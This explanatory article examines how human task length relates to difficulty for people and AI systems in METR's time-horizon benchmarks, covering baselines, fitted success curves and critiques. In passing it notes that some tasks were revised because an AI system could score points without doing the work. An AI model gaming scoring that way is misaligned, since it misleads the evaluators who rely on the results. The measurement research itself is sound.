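# How task length relates to difficulty for humans and AI in capability benchmarks

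## What task length and difficulty mean in a benchmark

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what AI systems can do. Some benchmarks also give each task a length, meaning the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bugs in open-source software, includes estimates of these times. METR, a research nonprofit, uses task length as the unit for reporting AI systems' abilities. Treating length as difficulty assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for both people and AI systems.

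Much of the evidence on task length and difficulty comes from tasks by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) or from other researchers' work on the data it publishes. METR formed in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it has about 30 people, is funded mainly by private philanthropy, and accepts free computing credits but no money from the large AI companies whose models it helps to test.

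### Why evaluators count in human time

AI systems quickly reach near-perfect scores on benchmarks, and scores on the harder tests that replace them can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of GPT-2, from 2019, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, which could write complex programs in one go. No existing test had both questions easy enough for GPT-2 and questions hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore pooled several collections of tasks and timed people on every task, which put tasks as different as a question about file names and a full day of research engineering on a common scale.

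Task length is also measured in a familiar unit, time. Psychologists and educational testers have long used item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, from records of which test-takers solved which items. An IRT scale has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI progress, uses IRT. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the index can merge many benchmarks into one number, but that this number is harder to interpret than a length of time.

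An IRT model estimates a task's difficulty for AI systems from their results, whereas human time is measured independently of those results, so the results can contradict it. For example, every AI system that tries a task may solve it even though it takes people eight hours.

METR had a reason to expect this to be uncommon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its first study, observes that AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) often seem to fail because they struggle to link long sequences of actions, more than because they lack the skill or knowledge for any single step. If so, a task with more steps should be harder for them, and it will usually take a person longer too.

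### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

**Human time**, the usual meaning of "task length", is the measured or estimated time a skilled person takes to complete a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts at its tasks. Each attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average based on ratios. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When a task has too few successful baselines or none, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks in METR's 228-task suite at 29%.

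How long a task takes depends on who does it, so a benchmark's designers have to choose whose time to use. METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and warns that somebody already familiar with the project might need much less. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. AI agents' success on those issues was consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

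**The human success rate** is the share of baselines, on one task or on all tasks of a given length, that pass the scoring. Human time contains almost no information about it, because the average leaves out failed attempts. Suppose every baseliner finishes one task in about an hour, while only half finish another task in that time and the rest fail. Both tasks get a human time of one hour, though most people would call the second one harder. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised METR's estimates of what AI systems can do by 28 to 47%.

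**AI difficulty** is how hard a task is for AI systems, inferred from which systems solve it and how often. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in AI difficulty. In an example from METR, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded on every run for around a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system's 50% average success rate on tasks of one length is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on any particular task of that length.

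**The time an AI system takes** is a fourth quantity, which METR's capability measurements do not use. A "two-hour" result does not mean the system can work unattended for two hours. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things. METR does not publish the exact times, which vary with the company that runs the model and how the evaluator sets up the agent.

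Measuring task length also requires a rule for what counts as one task. Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Searching an enormous text for a few scattered facts doesn't qualify as one long task either, because the text can also be divided among many people. METR wants units of work that can't be trivially split up. Its model example is repairing a complex system in which each fix uncovers a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The rule excludes tasks that are long only because they are repetitive, which are the most obvious cases where greater length would not mean greater difficulty.

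### METR's task collections

Kwa and colleagues describe the original March 2025 suite as 170 tasks from three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds. In one, the person picks the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. Another 97 tasks came from Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) and take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven machine-learning research engineering problems, each rated at eight hours.

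A few examples illustrate the task lengths. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Finding and fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the rules must be worked out from examples. Making a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks begin to resemble stand-alone paid projects at around one hour.

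The definition of success varies somewhat between collections. An AI system passes an HCAST task if it reaches the target score that the human baseliners were also trying to reach. RE-Bench problems are open-ended, so METR fixed their human time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. For these seven tasks, the human time is a time budget, whereas for other tasks it is how long people needed.

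Many tasks are also near-copies of one another. METR groups these tasks into families because a system that solves one will probably solve the others. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

In January 2026 METR released an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a system could score points without doing the work. The new suite has 228 tasks, in 79 families by Nguyen and Fithian's count. Tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR measured human times for only five of those 31. The other 26 have estimated times, which weakens any test of whether length tracks difficulty, because an expert estimating how long a task would take may rely partly on how hard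 it looks.

Even the larger suite soon had too few long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that evaluators need some tasks a system can solve and some it cannot in order to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and its result had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder, and METR now marks any result above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

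METR published its next update on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks, judging by estimates of how much time people would need, and also some that are more open-ended. In one task, AI systems had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these extend the benchmark beyond longer tasks to ones whose answers a program can't simply check.

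### Time horizon and slope

METR summarises each AI system by its time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the system's fitted success rate equals 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the human time at which it equals 80%. To find them, METR runs the system several times on every task, records each run as a success or a failure, and fits a curve of this form:

log-odds of success = slope × log₂(time horizon / human time)

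The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they equal zero when the chance of success is 50%. The log₂ term counts the doublings from the task's length to the horizon. It equals 1 for a task half as long as the horizon, 2 for a task a quarter as long, and −1 for a task twice as long. "Time horizon" in the formula means the 50% horizon, because a task of exactly that length makes the right-hand side zero. The slope is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles.

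A system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has about a 77% chance of success on a task that takes humans 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which gives odds of about 3.3 to 1. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Human time | log₂(60 minutes / human time) | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
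|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

We can find the 80% horizon by solving the formula for task length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.386. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, or a factor of about 5, which reduces 60 minutes to 12. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real systems, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Under the formula, that range corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

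The slope shows how strongly a system's success depends on task length, though the horizon gets more attention. If the same system had a slope of 0.1, its 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes, but its chance of success would be 55% on a 15-minute task and 45% on a four-hour one, and its 80% horizon would be about a quarter of a second. Knowing a task's length would barely help predict the result. One cause of a flat slope is wide variation in AI difficulty among tasks of equal length, as in the GPT-5 example. The system then fails some short tasks and solves some long ones, so its average success changes only slowly with length.

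A system can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. The model o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the original study but completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is therefore wrong to introduce the horizon, in nearly these words, as the longest task a system can do, though it then gives the correct method. The horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite, because the fitted curve averages over them. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributed these changes mainly to the changed tasks and to chance variation between runs. The formula also assumes that a system's log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the human time for a task doubles, which Nguyen and Fithian dispute.

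### What the evidence has to settle

The definition of human time does not guarantee that people fail more often on longer tasks. A task could take a long time even though nearly everybody completes it.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a program can check. Even if AI systems' success rates fall steeply as these tasks get longer, they may not fall as steeply on other kinds of work.

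If people and AI systems both fail more on longer tasks, the cause could be length itself or other features that long tasks tend to share. Each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. But long tasks may also require rarer knowledge or give less feedback along the way, and a short task with the same features might be just as hard. METR's task suite doesn't separate these explanations, because its shortest tasks are single steps, some of them multiple-choice, while its longest are whole projects from other collections. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which take under a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which take over a minute. The jump alone can't show whether length is responsible, because the kind of task changes at the same point.

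## Timed human attempts: how success changes with task length

People fail more often on METR's longer tasks. About 95% of human attempts succeed on single-step tasks that take seconds, compared with 51% to 62% on tasks of a minute or more, depending on which of METR's counts is used. On many tasks that take hours, most people fail. The decline is partly due to harder tasks, but also to METR's choice of short tasks, its payment scheme and its eight-hour limit.

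### How METR collects baselines

Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks accounted for nearly all of that time, at about four and a half hours each. The other 249 attempts were at SWAA tasks. The human times for 21 HCAST tasks were estimates.

METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin's January 2026 critique, *Against the METR graph*, reports that 140 engineers made 563 attempts at tasks across the full HCAST collection, about four each. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempted software engineering tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks.

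The baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio, reviewed the recordings by hand to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts that used a forbidden AI tool. It paid $50 to $100 an hour, for up to eight hours per task, plus two bonuses. A baseliner who succeeded earned half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners had spent on the task. The fastest also earned their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. If the average was three hours, a baseliner paid $80 an hour would earn an extra $120 for succeeding and another $240 for being fastest.

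For RE-Bench, METR asked the same pool of people to get the best score they could in a fixed eight hours and let them use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues note that these tools may have raised the human scores and therefore the pass mark for AI systems.

METR timed its own employees on the SWAA tasks, using a web app that could measure times of a second or two. The clock started after the general instructions and stopped when the person answered. Four people attempted each multiple-choice task and three attempted each fill-in-the-blank task. They had one try at a multiple-choice question but could keep guessing at a blank until they got it right or skipped it. METR then dropped every task that more than one person had failed, which cut the set from 71 tasks to 66. Part of the 95% success rate on short tasks is therefore due to allowing repeated guesses and dropping those tasks.

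### Success rates by length

METR gives two totals for the attempts behind its 286 successful baselines on longer tasks. It counts about 460 attempts in an appendix on HCAST, a success rate of 62%, and 558 in the main text for HCAST and RE-Bench together, a success rate of 51%. Kwa and colleagues plotted human success against task length and found that the rate was often below 50% on the longer tasks.

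They also fitted the human results with the curve METR uses for AI systems, which gave people a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an early 2026 forum post that uses METR's baseline data, estimates 98 minutes, with a slope of 0.38. The rates below are calculated from those two numbers.

| Human time | Fitted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% |
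| 15 minutes | 74% |
| 1 hour | 57% |
| 4 hours | 38% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 16 hours | 22% |

The human slope of 0.38 is gentler than the 0.54 to 0.69 typical of the AI systems in the original study, so task length predicts human success less sharply than AI success. Any theory of why longer tasks are harder has to allow for this difference. It may arise partly because each AI curve describes a single system, while the human curve pools many people. Strong baseliners may succeed on some long tasks and weak ones fail on some short ones, which would flatten the combined curve even if each person's own success falls steeply.

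Kwa and colleagues had expected a human horizon of about eight hours. METR was paying for up to eight hours per task, and on one natural reading of the measure, a person with eight hours to work should have an eight-hour horizon. The times of successful baselines are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so their geometric mean is close to their median. If everyone kept working until they finished, about half would complete an eight-hour task within eight hours, and more than half would complete any shorter one.

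The measured horizon is about a fifth of that. Kwa and colleagues consider it artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. If it were accurate, they note, the best AI systems would overtake people within seven months. One system in their revised study, o3, already had a longer horizon, at 110 minutes.

The eight-hour limit alone can't explain the gap. On a task with a human time of two hours, a person would have to take four times as long as the typical successful baseliner to reach the limit, yet the fitted success rate at two hours is only 47%. Either many people stopped for other reasons, or the task takes most people much longer than two hours and only the fastest finished.

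### Why people fail

Kwa and colleagues describe several reasons attempts failed but don't say how many failed for each reason, so nobody can remove the irrelevant failures from the human curve.

METR tried to match baseliners to tasks, but the tasks require a wide range of skills, and some baseliners lacked the expertise a task needed. A task that someone fails for lack of specialist knowledge may be hard for most people, but it may still be easy for an AI system that learned that knowledge in training.

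Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, asked Rein, a METR researcher, in effect whether rare knowledge should count as difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for those who know how, but far fewer people know how to do the second. If METR times only people who can do each task, the two look equally hard. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out, since AI systems can already answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, yet they often fail at ordinary errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He wants task length to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires. The human success rate also falls when a task needs knowledge that some baseliners lack, so it can differ from task length as a measure of difficulty even when both are accurate.

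Other people gave up. METR's reviewers saw baseliners abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The bonuses gave them a reason to quit, since a person who doubted they would succeed could expect to earn more by making a quick guess, or quitting, and moving on to an easier task. Quitting is still weak evidence of difficulty, because people are more likely to quit when they are making no progress. But it shows how hard the task looked when they stopped, which may not be how hard it was.

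A third group ran out of time. Statisticians call these attempts censored. Such an attempt shows only that the person needed more time than they spent, not that they would have failed. abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, points out how the eight-hour limit distorts human times. Suppose one task takes people from one to 10 hours and another takes from one to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. For both tasks, the people who finish within eight hours have times spread evenly between one and eight, so METR would give both a human time of about four hours. But 78% of people would finish the first task within the limit, and only 7% would finish the second.

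People also fail tasks because the tasks themselves are faulty. METR made sure that at least one person, often a staff member working outside the baseline rules, had completed every task, so none is impossible. Some tasks still had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and METR later revised or removed dozens with problems like these. Failing such a task shows little about how hard the intended work is, although an AI system may fail for the same reason. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that people's failures on tasks that require guesswork may be relevant to AI systems.

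The clearest sign that a task is hard is that someone with suitable skills kept trying and still failed, even though the task was sound. Rein agrees that such a failure is informative, but he thinks METR would need more people per task to use it properly. In a note on the limitations of its time horizons, METR (2026) says it left out failed baselines because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It adds that its measured task lengths would increase if it treated each failure as a sign that the task takes longer than the time spent. ErnestScribbler attempted this correction.

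### Maintainers and contractors on the same issues

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They split one issue in two, recorded how long the regular maintainers took to fix them all, and asked outside contractors from the baseliner pool to attempt them as well. Maintainers then scored the work as they would a colleague's, where 1 meant they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 meant it had small faults, 0.25 meant it needed changes first, and 0 meant it was fundamentally wrong.

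The study gives times for both groups on four of the six resulting tasks. The last column shows the average score of o1, the strongest of the three AI models METR ran on them.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0 |
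| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |

The lowest ratio between the two groups' times, about 5.5, comes from issue 8. The contractor's work on that issue wasn't good enough to accept, so a finished fix would have taken longer. The contractor on the second part of issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task.

The ratio varies too much for one group's times to be a constant multiple of the other's. Issue 8 took maintainers four times as long as each of the others, but it took the contractor only 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. This is probably because contractors had to learn the code before they could fix anything, which added a lot of time to every issue, however simple. Some had to look up DVC, a tool the project used, or remind themselves of a statistical method.

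METR's ordinary baselines have a smaller version of the same problem. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Human times for short tasks therefore depend heavily on how long the instructions take to read.

Issue 11 shows why contractors' times fitted the AI results better. It asked for simple comments in 10 files, and a maintainer did it in under five minutes, but the AI models failed in about 30 runs. The models should solve five-minute tasks fairly often, so their failure is less surprising if the task's length is taken to be the contractor time of 93 minutes. METR concluded that its time horizons probably correspond better to the work of people who are new to a project.

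This evidence is thin, with four pairs of times and three models. The two issues that o1 could fix took contractors less time (69 and 81 minutes) than the two it couldn't (93 and 113 minutes), but the gap is narrow. The models and the contractors also struggled for different reasons, since the models knew the tools that puzzled the contractors but had trouble keeping track of a large codebase. Both groups were slow or unsuccessful compared with the maintainers, so their results may correlate even if different features of the task caused them.

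METR says its human times are probably longer than an expert who knows the context would need. But Kwa and colleagues say the times for long tasks are probably too short, because they leave out everyone who failed.

### Comparing AI with people at each length

If the people METR hired succeed on only 30% of eight-hour tasks, an AI system that succeeds on 40% of them does better than they do, even though its 50% time horizon is shorter than eight hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues from cases like this that researchers who want to know when AI will match people should compare its success rate with the human rate at each task length. A fixed 50% threshold is higher than the human rate on long tasks and lower on short ones.

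The post proposes a different horizon, the task length at which the AI and human success curves cross. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the baseliners, but its success rate fell faster with task length, and the curves crossed at about 4.5 hours. That crossing implies a slope of about 0.57 for GPT-5. With that slope, its fitted success rate is about 66% on one-hour tasks, against 57% for people, and 17% on 16-hour tasks, against 22% for people.

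The formula for the crossing comes from setting the two log-odds equal:

log₂(crossing) = (AI slope × log₂(AI horizon) − human slope × log₂(human horizon)) / (AI slope − human slope)

As the AI slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing moves towards infinity. This helps explain why the post finds that the crossing doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. To beat people at every length, an AI would need a slope no steeper than theirs and a higher success rate on short tasks. To keep a 50% success rate at every length, it would need a success rate that stops falling as tasks get longer, and people's success rates also fall with length.

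The author also questions what METR's longer task lengths would mean. A task can be long because it has many routine parts or because it contains something hard, such as proving a difficult theorem. People can be reliable on very long routine tasks, but not necessarily on hard ones. Anyone who extends METR's trend to month-long tasks assumes that the mix of the two stays the same, and no human has attempted tasks that long for METR. The author says the human curve implies a success rate of about 3% at one month, which matches a month of 730 clock hours. For the 167 working hours that METR counts as a month, the curve gives about 7%.

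METR replies that its payment scheme makes the human curve too low to serve as a standard. Contractors could earn more by abandoning a hard task, so their results don't show what motivated professionals would achieve. The post acknowledges that the baselines are weak but considers them better than a threshold with no measured connection to human performance.

The post's results depend heavily on the quality of the human baselines. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the author calculated a crossing of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The model's slope of 0.40 was almost the same as the human slope of 0.38, so the denominator was tiny. The author warned against reading much into the number and recalculated it with a hypothetical stronger human baseline, which left success on very short tasks unchanged but raised success at 16 hours from 22% to 50%. The crossing for Claude Opus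 4.5 dropped to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier system.

METR's explanation for the low human success rate could easily account for a change of that size, since somewhat better motivation or fewer people quitting would be enough to double the success rate on the longest tasks. Pooling many baseliners adds to the problem because it flattens the human slope, and the crossing depends on the difference between slopes. The post makes a good case that 50% isn't a human standard, but METR's data can't yet provide a better one for long tasks.

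A fixed 50% success threshold can also be useful to someone deciding whether to give a task to an AI system, because they may care about its chance of success whether or not a contractor would have failed too.

### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin considers the human data too weak to support any general claim. METR's 97 HCAST tasks have 286 successful baselines, an average of about three per task, from people recruited through one social network. He argues that this group is too small and too closely connected to show how long software engineers in general take. He also objects that participants were paid by the hour, so those who worked more slowly earned more.

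The hourly pay is a less serious problem than Witkin suggests. Baseliners who dawdled risked losing a speed bonus equal to the hourly rate for the average length of the task, and they could have spent the extra time earning the same rate on another task, with a chance of another bonus. Kwa and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, that the scheme encouraged people to quit too soon. Neither Witkin nor METR measured how pay changed behaviour. Both effects could occur if people worked slowly on tasks they expected to finish and quit the others early.

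Each task's human time is imprecise because it is based on few baselines. But METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, with the longest about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so an error of a factor of two in one task's time is small by comparison. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the actual spread between baseliners, and their projections changed little. They also repeated the analysis with only the fastest baseline on each task, with only the slowest, and with only the baseliners whose abilities they trusted most, and report that their main results largely held. Random errors in human time tend to make the link between length and success look weaker than it is, so they are unlikely to have created it.

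Three baselines per task may not be enough to show which of two tasks of similar length is longer, such as when one has a measured time of one hour and the other two. Human success rates are even less certain. When three out of five people pass a task, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. METR can therefore estimate human success for a group of tasks, but hardly for any single one. Each baseliner also attempted several tasks, so even the group estimates rest on fewer independent results than the number of attempts suggests.

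Witkin is right that the sample doesn't represent software engineers in general. METR wasn't trying to represent the general public, since Rein says it wants people who would plausibly do such work, but the choice of professionals still matters. If METR's baseliners were all twice as fast as typical engineers, every task would look half as long, but the order of the tasks and the slopes of the curves would stay the same. The comparison with maintainers shows that differences between groups can be less uniform, because contractors were slowest relative to maintainers on the quickest issues. A different sample could therefore change the order of the tasks as well as their measured lengths.

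METR didn't collect more baselines mainly because of the cost. In a reply to abstractapplic, Thomas Kwa, the study's lead author, said METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselines and had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error margins. As a result, the longest tasks have the poorest data. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of these tasks have no baselines, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

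abstractapplic, who wrote one of the HCAST tasks, describes how one such estimate came about. No baseliner ever completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom abstractapplic had recruited, and METR paid both of them more if the number was higher. abstractapplic says that both were honest. Even so, METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. When abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis without any estimated tasks, the projected date for month-long tasks hardly changed, possibly because the AI systems of the time failed nearly all of the estimated tasks anyway. abstractapplic warned that this might not hold for later systems.

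## AI runs on the same software tasks: how success falls with human time

On METR's software tasks, AI systems succeed less often when a task takes humans longer. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in average AI success. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and human time is a much poorer guide to which of two tasks of similar length an AI system is more likely to fail.

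### The correlation across all tasks

Kwa and colleagues ran 16 models released between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to o3, about eight times each on every task. They averaged the models' success rates on each task and fitted a straight line to the averages:

average success rate = 0.66 − 0.07x

Here x is the logarithm of human time, which makes sense only if it counts doublings from one minute. If it were a natural logarithm, the line would give the average model a 23% success rate on eight-hour tasks, about as high as the rate for o3, the best model in the study.

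Each doubling of human time therefore lowers the average success rate by seven percentage points, from 66% at one minute to 25% at one hour and 4% at eight hours. A straight line can't be right at the extremes, since it gives success rates above 100% for tasks shorter than two seconds and below zero for tasks longer than about 11.5 hours. The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each system stays between 0% and 100%.

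Kwa and colleagues give the line's R², the share of variation it accounts for, as 0.83 beside their graph and about 0.80 in their text. R² is high partly because the task lengths span nearly 17 doublings, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate choosing a file name from a day of research engineering.

By a rough calculation, human time predicts AI success much less well over a smaller range of task lengths. If the tasks were spread evenly over the 17 doublings, an R² of 0.80 would mean that a typical task's success rate was about 17 percentage points above or below the fitted line. One doubling of human time changes the expected rate by only seven points. If the spread around the line is the same at every length, R² falls to about 0.2 among tasks that take people 15 minutes to four hours. A task that takes people twice as long as another would be harder for AI systems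 only about 61% of the time, and one that takes eight times as long would be harder about 81% of the time.

The link may be even weaker among the shorter of these tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as human time rises from two to 30 minutes.

### Differences between tasks of equal length

Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Length explains part of this, because every model does worse on longer tasks. But they report that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, and that selecting easier tasks raises every model's time horizon, while selecting harder ones lowers it. Some of the remaining variation must therefore come from features other than length that make a task easy or hard for many models at once.

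When METR moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose and its estimates for GPT-4 fell, which fits this explanation. Both suites measure tasks in human time. If human time fully determined difficulty, new tasks would make the estimates more precise without shifting them in any consistent direction. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

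METR also changed the software it uses to run AI agents, but that seems to have mattered less. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software and got nearly the same horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. Chance could explain some of the shift, since the new estimates were generally within the old confidence intervals.

The new tasks also lowered METR's estimate of how long the time horizons of leading systems had taken to double since 2024, from 109 days to 89. The choice of tasks can therefore affect a benchmark's measured trend, even if every human time is correct.

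### How individual systems compare

The average line combines very different models. GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, while o3's was 110 minutes. A curve fitted to a single model gives a better picture of what it can do at each task length.

The table below compares the average line with the curves for two later systems on the original suite. GPT-5's curve uses the 137-minute horizon and 0.57 slope from the comparison with human baseliners. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which imply a slope of about 0.41.

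| Human time | Average of the 2019–2025 models | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 66% | 98% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 39% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 11% | 39% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 4% | 26% | 43% |

These are fitted values, so they smooth over any irregularities in the actual results. They suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 was no better than GPT-5 on tasks of 15 minutes or less, but much better on tasks of several hours. The Decoder also observed that Opus 4.5 had about the same 80% horizon as older models and did well mainly on longer tasks.

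Task length therefore predicted success less well for Claude Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5, possibly because Claude Opus 4.5's remaining failures had more to do with other features of the tasks. But Claude Opus 4.5's slope also depends on a small number of long tasks, and a few more failures on them would have made it steeper.

These 2025 results are now out of date. The next table gives METR's estimates on the newer suite, with Claude Opus 4.6's figures as Lee reported them in April 2026.

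| System | Year of release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

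Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in spring 2026, reached the top of the range that METR considers reliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the model completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours.

In about a year, the best systems went from failing half of METR's one-hour tasks to solving many of those that take people a working day or more. How difficult a task of a given length is for AI therefore depends on the system. Throughout this progress, longer tasks have remained harder on average.

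### What too few long tasks do to the estimates

The shortage of long tasks affected the estimates well before 2026. In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that were one to four hours long, and the horizons of several leading 2025 systems fell in that range. The Decoder cites Goel's critique but wrongly says the whole test covers 14 samples, when the suite had 170 tasks.

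Fourteen tasks over two doublings of human time is seven per doubling. If the tasks are evenly spaced and have equal weight, a system whose horizon doubles should solve about seven more of them, because its whole curve moves one doubling to the right. Each extra task solved therefore raises the horizon by about 10%, and four raise it by almost half. A model that learned to do a few tasks of the right kind could noticeably improve its result.

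Goel goes further, arguing that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from its method. With METR's fitted curve, each additional task a new model solves raises the horizon by a fixed percentage. METR also tends to measure models it expects to set a record, on the kinds of tasks developers are trying to improve at. To illustrate the argument, Goel tried to derive horizons from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it solved.

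That should roughly work because METR's fitted curve must predict nearly the same number of successes as the system achieved. So for a given slope, the overall success rate determines the horizon, and which tasks the system solved affects the horizon only by changing the slope.

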